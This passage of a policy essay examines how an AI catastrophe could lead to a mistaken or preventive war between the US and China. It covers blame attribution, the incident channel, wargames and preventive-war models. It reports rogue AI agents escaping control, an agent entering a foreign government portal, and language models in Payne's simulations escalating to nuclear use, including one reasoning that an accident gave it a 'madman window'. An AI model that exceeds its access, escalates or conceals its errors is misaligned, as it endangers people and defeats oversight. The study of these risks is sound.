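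The adviser has to estimate how likely that discovery would be under each explanation. Suppose the probability is 0.6 if the state did it, since a careful state might have used servers elsewhere. It is 0.3 for terrorists and 0.5 for a rogue AI, which might use any large group of servers it could get into. The adviser then applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, by multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihood and dividing each product by their total so that the results add up to 1.

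| Explanation | Probability before | Likelihood of the evidence | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Terrorists | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Rogue AI | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The discovery raises the probability that the rival did it only from 0.5 to 0.59. Although it sounds damning on television, the discovery is almost as likely if a rogue AI did it. It mostly lowers the probability that the terrorists did it.

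The adviser's conclusion depends more on the starting probabilities than on the evidence from the servers. If the attack came during a crisis over Taiwan, the adviser might start at 0.8 for the rival, 0.08 for terrorists and 0.12 for a rogue AI. The same evidence would then raise the probability that the rival was responsible to 0.85.

Better evidence can reverse the conclusion. Suppose investigators in the original example learn that the rival's own power grid has failed in the same way. The probability of this might be 0.1 if the rival launched the attack, 0.4 if terrorists did and 0.8 if a rogue AI did. The probability that the rival was responsible would then fall to 0.17, and a rogue AI would become the leading explanation at 0.69. The briefing in the Robot Insurgency exercise included a clue of this sort, a report of similar attacks around the world. Such a clue is not decisive, since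 an attacker might damage its own systems to divert blame.

Whether 0.59 is enough to act on depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is guilty, *C* the harm of attacking an innocent state, and *B* the harm of failing to respond to a guilty one. Retaliation has the lower expected cost only if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the adviser should recommend retaliation. If attacking an innocent state is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. To raise the probability of guilt from 0.59 to 0.9, investigators would need further evidence that is about six times as likely if the rival is guilty as if it is innocent.

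Attacking a nuclear-armed rival by mistake could kill millions of people, so the threshold should be very high. This is the best reason to think that leaders would wait. But they might come to see waiting as equally deadly. If a president believes that a second attack will come on Thursday and kill a million people, *B* grows and the threshold falls. The RAND players leaned towards more aggressive options for this reason. A president might also choose a limited response, such as a cyberattack on Chinese military networks, which would have a lower threshold than a missile strike.

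### Four cases of uncertain blame

No government has blamed an AI catastrophe on the wrong state. Three older incidents and one from 2026 test parts of the argument.

The American battleship USS *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898, killing more than 260 of its crew. Cuba was then a Spanish colony in revolt, and much of the American press blamed Spain. A US Navy court of inquiry concluded in March that a mine had set off the ship's ammunition, but did not say who had laid it. The United States went to war with Spain in April. In 1976, a team under Admiral Hyman Rickover found that the explosion had probably started inside the ship, perhaps from a fire in a coal bunker. Some later investigators have disagreed, and the cause is still disputed.

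The *Maine* shows that a war can follow a probable accident even when nobody has to rush. American leaders had about ten weeks and waited for an investigation, which probably reached the wrong conclusion. Spain had proposed a joint inquiry, but the United States declined. The mistake was at most one cause of the war. Many Americans already wanted to intervene because of Spain's brutal treatment of Cubans, and historians disagree about how much difference the explosion made. Spain was much weaker than the United States and could not threaten American cities, so *C* in the formula was small for Washington.

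The stakes were far higher on 15 November 2022, when a missile hit the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border, and killed two people. Russia was bombarding Ukraine that day. Early news reports cited an American intelligence official who said Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a NATO member. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, blamed Russia and called for action. Poland put some forces on higher alert. Within hours, President Biden said the missile was unlikely to have come from Russia, given its path. The next day, Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile that had gone astray.

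Here the second and third premises held for a few hours, but the fourth did not. Leaders of NATO countries had a strong suspect, dead citizens and an ally urging them to act, and they still checked first. Checking was easier, though, because the missile followed a trajectory through airspace that allied radar had been monitoring closely. An AI agent that moves through rented servers in four countries leaves no comparable track, although its operators' records might help. Two deaths also put much less pressure on a government than a catastrophe would.

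On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile without a warhead into Pakistan. It flew more than 100 kilometres into the country and crashed near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. Pakistan's air force tracked it and knew where it had come from, so the uncertainty was about whether India had launched it on purpose. India took two days to say publicly that a technical malfunction during maintenance had caused the launch. The two armies already had a hotline, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan straight away, and Pakistan later demanded to know why.

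Pakistan protested and called for a joint investigation, but it did not retaliate. Both countries have nuclear weapons and had fought in the air three years earlier, so this is evidence that rivals can get through a frightening accident without escalating. It is also evidence that a government may stay silent when it most needs to speak. Officials who have just fired a missile by mistake may not know what happened, or may hope that nobody finds out. Pakistan had to interpret two days of silence, and it may have helped that there was only one missile and that it did little damage.

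Only the most recent case involves AI. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal that holds data on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The harm was nowhere near a catastrophe, and conflict was never likely because Australia is a close American ally. But the Australian government was not told until September, so it went about three months without an explanation from the company whose agent was responsible.

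The researcher Christopher LaRoche writes that if agents like these reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes his article, which he wrote for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Australian case strengthens his point. If a Chinese agency had found the intruder in June, it would have seen an American company's system inside a government network, and Washington might have had nothing to tell it.

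These cases support the premises about uncertainty and suspicion more than the one about hasty retaliation. Pakistan and the NATO countries held back when a mistake could have meant nuclear war. The United States went to war in 1898, but its enemy was weak and it had other reasons to fight. None of the four governments had just lost a large part of its population, so the cases cannot show how leaders would behave after that.

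### The US–China incident channel

The main remedy governments have adopted is an incident channel, a direct line on which the United States and China would tell each other about serious AI incidents. In the opening example, the laboratory would report its escaped agents to Washington, Washington would alert Beijing, and Chinese engineers would look for them on servers in Shanghai before the power failed. If the blackout happened anyway, both governments would already know about the agents, and the American president would consider them a possible cause before anyone mentioned China.

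Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The proposal left out controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the system at their Washington summit later that week. The two governments' announcements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and China refers to "AI incidents".

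The two leaders also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That could matter as much as the AI channel, because the officials who learn that an agent has escaped may not be the ones deciding whether to put missiles on alert.

AFP reported that officials would settle the details at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Earlier that month, according to The Straits Times, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also said that either country should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17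 November that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The reports from Shenzhen did not settle either point. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that a day earlier, in Shenzhen, he had promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate the technology.

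The most specific result was an understanding about weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The agreement would go further than the one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If both armies kept to it, no automated system could retaliate against the wrong country without a person's approval. People could still make the same mistake, and RAND's human players considered moving against China.

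The channel is so far only an agreement in principle, and several things could make it fail. In The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. Under a narrow definition, neither government would have to report an escaped agent that had not yet done harm. A very broad one could produce so many alerts that officials might ignore the important one.

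Unofficial talks could help. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have met since 2019 to discuss AI and security, and they have proposed working from a shared glossary of AI terms. "Loss of control," for example, already means different things to engineers and soldiers within one country, and an alert that used the phrase would also have to be understood in translation. However, the experts cannot commit their governments to anything, and a glossary would not determine when an official must call the other government.

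Each side also has to believe what the other tells it, and both guilty and innocent governments would deny an attack. In the earlier example, suspicion of the rival stood at 0.59. If a guilty rival would deny responsibility with a probability of 0.9 and an innocent one with a probability of 0.95, a denial lowers suspicion only to 0.58. If the rival instead hands over server records that outsiders can check, which a guilty state would do with a probability of 0.2 and an innocent one with a probability of 0.7, suspicion falls to 0.29. These numbers are also invented, but the example illustrates why the channel would need to carry evidence as well as assurances.

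Governments may be reluctant to share that evidence because server records could reveal how a country's networks work or what its best models can do. CBS News reports that Trump said after the September summit that the United States was ahead in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up". He was talking about sharing technology in general, not about emergencies, but officials who share this view might withhold records that would prove their country's innocence.

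Another weakness of the channel is that it is part of the trade talks. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue within their economic and trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, reports that they scheduled the next one for 27 November and prepared it under the same arrangement. This gives AI regular meetings and senior negotiators, but it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) describes a fragile trade truce that is due to expire in January, and China has threatened countermeasures against new American limits on chips. If either government suspended the trade talks in protest, it might suspend the AI talks too.

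Even a working line is useful only if someone answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. This is one reason to practise before there is anything to argue about, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for such "a habit of talking". Officials who have exchanged routine messages every month may be more willing to trust an alarming one. The line would also have to survive the disaster. Players in one run of the RAND exercise pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have got into much of the world's telecommunications, and asked for a secure system that did not depend on them.

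Companies may not tell their own governments about an incident, and this objection would be the hardest to meet through diplomacy. A president cannot warn Beijing about an escaped agent he doesn't know about. The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to report such incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report some of them to a state office, usually within 15 days, which is twice as long as the RAND players had to wait for their answer. The law's definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent that entered a foreign website and hurt nobody might not count.

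Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told AFP that Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal anything that might damage their reputations, because they are already struggling to win trust abroad. He also thinks some Chinese models, though behind the best American ones, are capable enough to "cause some real trouble". If a Chinese or American company hid an incident, its government could deny responsibility in good faith and be wrong. The other government might later discover the truth, conclude that it had been lied to, and be less willing to believe the next denial.

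Laws requiring companies to report quickly would therefore make the channel more useful, particularly if they covered escapes that had not yet caused harm. Companies that reported promptly would need some protection from punishment, or their lawyers might advise them to wait until they were certain. Such laws would still miss agents that had escaped without their developers' knowledge, and models that criminals had stolen or downloaded. Russia would also remain outside the arrangement. Trump, Xi and Putin met together in Shenzhen, but KJZZ reports that they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

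## Whether a crisis after the catastrophe would escalate to war

Suppose no warning comes through the incident channel, and the American president wrongly blames China for the winter blackout. The two governments would still have to make several decisions before they were at war. The president might order the Pacific Fleet to sea as a precaution. China might respond by moving its mobile missile launchers out of their bases, so that an American strike could not destroy them there. American analysts would then see empty bases in satellite photographs and have to tell the president whether China was protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them.

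This is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side reads the other's act as more hostile than intended. Both governments in the example order their moves for defence, whereas in accidental escalation nobody orders the act, as when India's missile flew into Pakistan. The political scientist Barry Posen argued in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) that NATO could threaten Soviet nuclear weapons without intending to, because non-nuclear attacks on Soviet air defences and submarines would also weaken the nuclear force. Soviet leaders might then have concluded that NATO was trying to disarm them.

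### How AI could speed up a crisis

AI could shorten the time each side's staff needs to choose targets and issue orders, though not the half hour or so a missile takes to fly between the United States and China. If Chinese planners could prepare an attack in ten minutes instead of a day, an American president would take a larger risk by waiting overnight for better intelligence. The ability to retaliate from missile submarines would be less of a reason to wait if the president suspected that AI agents had got into the submarines' communications.

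Damaged communications would also make it harder for each side to explain its actions. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small practice charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to signal it to surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and its crew did not know whether war had begun. By some crew members' accounts, the captain considered firing a nuclear torpedo until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. A catastrophe that cut off power and satellites could leave many commanders at once out of contact and unsure whether war had begun.

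Automated defences might respond to each other faster than anyone could intervene. Suppose American and Chinese drones near Taiwan both had instructions to fire on any aircraft that targeted them. One faulty sensor could start a battle before any officer noticed the error. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, has warned of a "flash war" similar to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacting to one another's sales helped push American share prices down by about 9 percent, mostly within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, but no equivalent institution can pause two rival armies.

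AI can also give leaders false intelligence. The intelligence may be a forgery, like U3's in Clymer's story, or a chatbot's wrong answer that an analyst trusted.

### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The simulated crises included a contest over resources, a test of an alliance, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

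On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose both a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The two sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from Herman Kahn's 44-rung ladder from 1965. Payne scored the options from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions.

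Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game it played against a copy of itself. Payne's percentages correspond to the following numbers of sides. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic strikes are attacks on the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Sent nuclear signals, such as alerts | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
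|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Across all games, 32 of the 42 sides played by the models used nuclear weapons. Payne also reports that both sides sent nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, but this is not a rate of nuclear use, because an alert counts as a signal.

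Eight of the 30 options available to the models were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of all actions. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour a great deal. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons when playing one of its six sides, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them when playing all eight of its sides, and it won six games. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. If the deadline was the cause, the result is relevant to leaders who have just been through a catastrophe, since they may believe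 they have only days before a second attack.

### The accident rule

The main criticism of these results concerns how the game produced accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, even an alert, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. The game never substituted a milder action, and accidents never happened below the nuclear threshold, which was only nine rungs short of all-out war.

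With a rule like this, most long games will include an accident. If the chance is 10 percent per action, the probability of at least one accident in 20 nuclear-level actions is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Payne found accidents in 86 percent of games, but once the models had reached the nuclear rungs, the frequency of accidents depended mostly on the rule he chose. Real accidents with nuclear forces are much rarer, and some do not make matters worse, such as when an order fails to arrive or a missile fails to launch.

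The criticism greatly weakens the most alarming result, because models deliberately started an all-out nuclear war in one of the 21 games, not three. Gemini chose it by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 never chose it. In one game it chose a wider campaign of nuclear strikes, and in another a final nuclear warning. Each game turned that choice into all-out war and ended before GPT-5.2 could explain that there had been a mistake. Payne acknowledges this in his results, although some of his footnotes still describe all-out war as the model's choice.

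An accident could also have turned a nuclear demonstration into a strike, so the rates of tactical nuclear use are probably somewhat too high. But the rule did not apply to concessions, so it cannot explain why the models never made one. The more general finding that these models were often willing to use nuclear weapons in this game also still holds.

It is less clear what we can learn from the game about real crises. Every game had a winner, the models that escalated won often, and nobody died. Payne also gave one of the two leaders a risk-tolerant personality. No people played the same games, so we do not know whether they would have been more restrained.

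Only the side that had an accident knew it was one, and the models sometimes treated this as an opportunity. GPT-5.2 reasoned that its own accident had opened a "'madman' window" because the opponent might now think it unpredictable. A government that reasoned the same way after a mistaken launch would have a motive to stay silent, and even a working incident channel would not help.

### What human players have done

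Some evidence suggests that people are more cautious than models. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams in the same crisis. The people and the models agreed on a good deal, but according to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Lamparth's team used older models than Payne did, and newer ones may behave differently.

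A larger wargame with human players tested whether a government would fire its nuclear weapons while it still could if it learned that an enemy might have hacked the systems that control them. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer studied this with 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Teams led a fictional country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers varied whether a team's own nuclear control systems were vulnerable to hacking and whether it had a way to hack the rival's.

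Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues were more worried about the teams that could hack their rival. Those teams tended to be overconfident in their cyber weapon and to plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. This suggests that after an AI catastrophe, a frightened country with damaged computers might be less dangerous than a country that believed it could disable its opponent's missiles. Vulnerability was still worrying, because it encouraged teams to authorize commanders in advance to launch, or to automate the response, so that hackers could not prevent retaliation.

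People also seem to see a cyberattack as less of an escalation than a physical attack. In survey experiments that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a physical attack that did the same damage. If leaders share this view, they would be less likely to go to war over hacked power stations than over bombed ones.

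The players in RAND's exercise, who knew far more about security than the average member of the public, were prepared to treat a Chinese cyberattack as an act of war. That attack turned vehicles and drones into weapons, which may have made it look more like physical force. A months-long blackout might look less like physical force, because people could at first take it for a technical fault and see it as an atrocity only as the deaths mounted.

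The games with human players suggest that fear alone does not usually push people to use nuclear weapons. But none of them put players in charge of a country that had just lost millions of people, and a game probably could not reproduce the effect of such a loss.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, American forces reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's error. According to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report that circulated through the American military during the war with Iran claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

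According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, so officers who received it had no obvious reason to treat it differently from any other.

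Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and found that it had misidentified the cargo, so they called the operation off. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that they did so before any action on the water and the ship continued its voyage.

CNN's report relies entirely on anonymous sources. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN. The network could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial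 or government product. Other outlets have repeated the story, but they all rely on CNN, so they do not corroborate it.

CNN's own article, from 18 September 2026, dates the event to "this spring". Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) places the report during the Iran war, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says only that the event happened earlier in 2026. No outlet gives a day or month.

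The false report was easier to believe because it fitted what American officials already suspected. CBS News' *U.S. intelligence detects signs China is weighing giving Iran advance radar systems* describes an assessment, made early in the war, that China was considering whether to supply Iran with advanced radars. An officer who had read that assessment would already have thought it fairly likely that a Chinese ship in the region was carrying something for Iran, and would have needed very little more from the chatbot to be convinced.

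One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which is probably an overstatement. According to The Maritime Executive, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but officials caught the error in time and the only result was wasted resources. An older case also suggests restraint. In 1993, the United States accused the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. Washington refused to apologise, and China was furious but did not use force.

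A boarding after an AI catastrophe would be more dangerous than either of these. Both countries' forces might already be on alert, and Chinese officers who had lost contact with Beijing might think the boarding was the start of a blockade. Even then, war would follow only if the capture of one ship led to shooting and the shooting spread.

### Whether leaders would hand over the decision

Some people reply that AI cannot start a nuclear war as long as leaders refuse to let it launch the weapons. They have good reason to expect leaders to refuse. American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 and again in 2026 that people should stay in control of launch decisions. Leaders also have strong selfish reasons to keep this power, because a mistaken launch by a machine would bring retaliation on their own country.

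The reply is weaker after a catastrophe. A government that has lost its capital once might fear losing its leaders again before they could give an order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to deal with a similar fear. If Perimeter detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it could pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. People still made the final decision, but the system helped determine who they were. A weakened state might also be tempted to automate more of the decision if it doubted that anyone would take its threats seriously. Payne cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which suggests that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them.

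Even if no leader hands the decision to AI, AI could still mislead the person who makes it. In the case of the Chinese ship, people wrote the question, accepted a chatbot's answer, passed it on and sent up the aircraft. Nobody had given the chatbot authority over the forces that prepared to board the ship.

The same thing has happened with nuclear warning data, without any AI. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles.

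That check worked because the officers could compare their screens with other sensors. An AI system that merged radar readings, satellite images and intercepted messages into one assessment could make errors harder to find, unless officers could still see the separate sources. The chatbot in the ship case had mixed public information with secret signals before the analyst read its answer.

People may also stop checking AI output. Defense One (2026) reports on Wharton School research which found that people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results. Users relied on the model's output even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several of CNN's sources said younger intelligence analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough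 scrutiny, and that some officials said the technology put analysts under pressure to work faster. Officials also said the government had no single standard for verifying what these systems produce.

Staff can miss a warning even when it is written down. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the American military overlooked a note identifying an Iranian school before a strike hit it in late February 2026. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's main AI targeting project, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had been a neglected career for two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

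AI might help with some of this by comparing a new report with its original sources and flagging any claim they did not support. It could also be allowed to object to an escalation but never to propose one. Simpler measures would help too, such as labelling any intelligence that a model helped to write and requiring a second source before forces move. The American military could have used any of these in the case of the ship, because preparing to board takes long enough for somebody to reread a report. A warning of incoming missiles would leave officers only minutes to do so.

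## Uneven damage and the fear of losing power for good

Governments could also go to war after a catastrophe without misunderstanding what happened or what other countries intended. Suppose a virus escapes from a laboratory run by AI, and investigators in every country agree that it was an accident. It kills a fifth of China's people but only 2 percent of Americans, because an American AI system designs a vaccine within weeks and American factories make the first doses. China's leaders do not think the United States meant to hurt them. They still have hundreds of nuclear warheads, but they expect Washington to be able to dictate terms to them within a few years, because many of their data centres have no staff and the American system is helping to build its own successor.

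China's leaders might decide to fight while they still can. That would make sense only if the gap between China and the United States were likely to widen, China had no American promise it could rely on, and war offered China something better than decline. The last condition is hard to believe when both countries have nuclear weapons.

### Why states fight when both lose by it

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when war is costly to both sides. Suppose two states claim an oil field worth $100 billion. The stronger state has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would cost each side $20 billion. War is then worth $40 billion on average to the stronger state and $20 billion to the weaker one. Any deal that gives the stronger state between $40 billion and $80 billion of the oil leaves both better off than fighting.

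Fearon gave several reasons why states might miss such a deal. They may bluff about their strength and so disagree about who would win. They may be fighting over something they cannot easily divide, such as a holy city. Or they may find a bargain that suits both today but that one will be strong enough to break later. He called this last difficulty a commitment problem, because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength. An American president could sincerely promise never to use AI against China, but a later president could break the promise, and no court could prevent it.

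A war that starts this way is preventive. The political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes prevention from pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it expects an attack very soon. China's leaders in the example fear how weak they will be in a few years, rather than an imminent attack. Levy notes that theorists count the commitment problem as one of only two or three ways rational states end up at war.

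### A model of the choice

*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) builds on the standard model of preventive war, which comes from Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell. In a simple version, two states divide a prize worth 1 each year, which stands for everything they compete over, such as territory, trade and influence. One state is in decline. It wins the whole prize for good with probability *p* if it goes to war today, or *q* if it waits until next year. War brings it a one-time loss of *C*, and it values next year's gains at a fraction *d* of this year's.

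A prize of 1 every year for ever is worth 1/(1 − *d*) today, so war today is worth

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *C*

Peace is worth at most

1 + *d* × [*q*/(1 − *d*) − *C*]

The 1 is the whole of this year's prize, which is the most the rising state could hand over to keep the peace. From next year on, the rising state will concede only just enough to stop its rival from fighting. The declining state can therefore expect no more from peace after this year than it would get from a war next year. It fights today if war is worth more than the best possible peace, which works out as

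(*p* − *dq*)/(1 − *d*) > 1 + *C*(1 − *d*)

When this holds, the declining state would go to war even if it were offered the whole prize today. The results below use *p* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.9. At that value of *d*, owning the whole prize forever is worth 10, so a war cost of 3 is less than a third of everything the two states compete over. A cost of 20 represents nuclear retaliation.

| Chance of winning next year (*q*) | Cost of war (*C*) | Left side | Right side | Result |
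|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | War |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1.5 | 3 | Peace |
| 0.58 | 3 | 0.78 | 1.3 | Peace |
| 0.58 | 20 | 0.78 | 3 | Peace |

When *q* is 0.5, the declining state fights if the cost of war, *C*, is below 5, but when *q* is 0.58 it would not fight even if war cost nothing, because its decline is slower. The rising state can compensate the declining state for a slow decline with a small concession every year, but no single year's concession is large enough to make up for a sudden one.

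Damage that is already done gives a state no reason to fight. If the plague cut China's chances of winning a war and those chances then stayed the same, *p* and *q* would be equal, and the left side would equal *p*, which cannot be more than 1. So a catastrophe creates this motive only if it also starts a further decline, for instance because the surviving AI keeps improving or because one country rebuilds much faster than the other.

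The formula needs a correction when war is very costly or nearly hopeless, because it assumes that the declining state would still fight next year if its rival offered it nothing. If the state would not fight then, the rival can take everything, and the state fights today only if *p*/(1 − *d*) − *C* is greater than 1. With *p* at 0.6, *C* must again be below 5, even if *q* falls to zero, so in this model no decline is steep enough to make a state accept a nuclear war.

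That conclusion depends on the prize being all a state can lose. China's leaders might expect a dominant United States to do them some further harm, *X*, such as overthrowing and imprisoning them. Waiting would then be worth 1 − 0.9*X*, and a nuclear war today would be worth 6 − 20 = −14. They would choose war only if *X* were above about 17, meaning they thought American domination nearly as bad as a nuclear war. Leaders who expected to lose their lives along with their power might think so, though most of their citizens, who would not be making the decision, probably would not.

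### The power that comes out ahead

The most direct study of preventive war over AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). They worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

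Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the paper's four main variables in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*). Each has a rough counterpart in the model, given here in parentheses: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect (the gap between *p* and *q*), how well an attack would work (*p*), what it would cost (*C*), and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway (the harm *X* that they expect if they wait). According to the paper, an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be rapid and the first country to get there will stay ahead.

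The finding about monopolies suggests that the country that suffers less in a catastrophe may be the more dangerous one afterwards. In the example, the United States has the only advanced AI still running, but China will eventually restaff its data centres. Suppose the United States has a 0.9 probability of winning a war now, but only 0.6 once China has recovered. If its losses from fighting were 5, the left side of the formula would be 3.6 and the right side 1.5, so it would attack. If its losses were 20, it would not attack, because a war would be worth −11 to it. The catastrophe might itself have reduced these losses by leaving China less able to retaliate, which would make an attack more likely.

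Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2011) reached similar results when they modelled how the spread of a new weapon can cause war. When one side already has the weapon, war is more likely if the other side's getting it would be likely to cause a large and lasting shift in power. When neither has it, war is more likely if they expect the weapon to benefit one side more, and if both fear that war will come anyway once one of them has it. An uneven catastrophe could create either situation, depending on whether a working AGI survived it.

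The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill were among those who saw a case for confronting the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. The United States had also come through the world war much less damaged than its rival, so this is about the closest historical parallel to a country that emerges from an AI catastrophe less damaged than its rival and with a monopoly on advanced AI. The United States did not attack, but it had few bombs in the early years, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe in response. A country with a monopoly on advanced AI might not face the same limits, so the American case is only moderate evidence that it would hold back.

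### What carries over from the race to AGI

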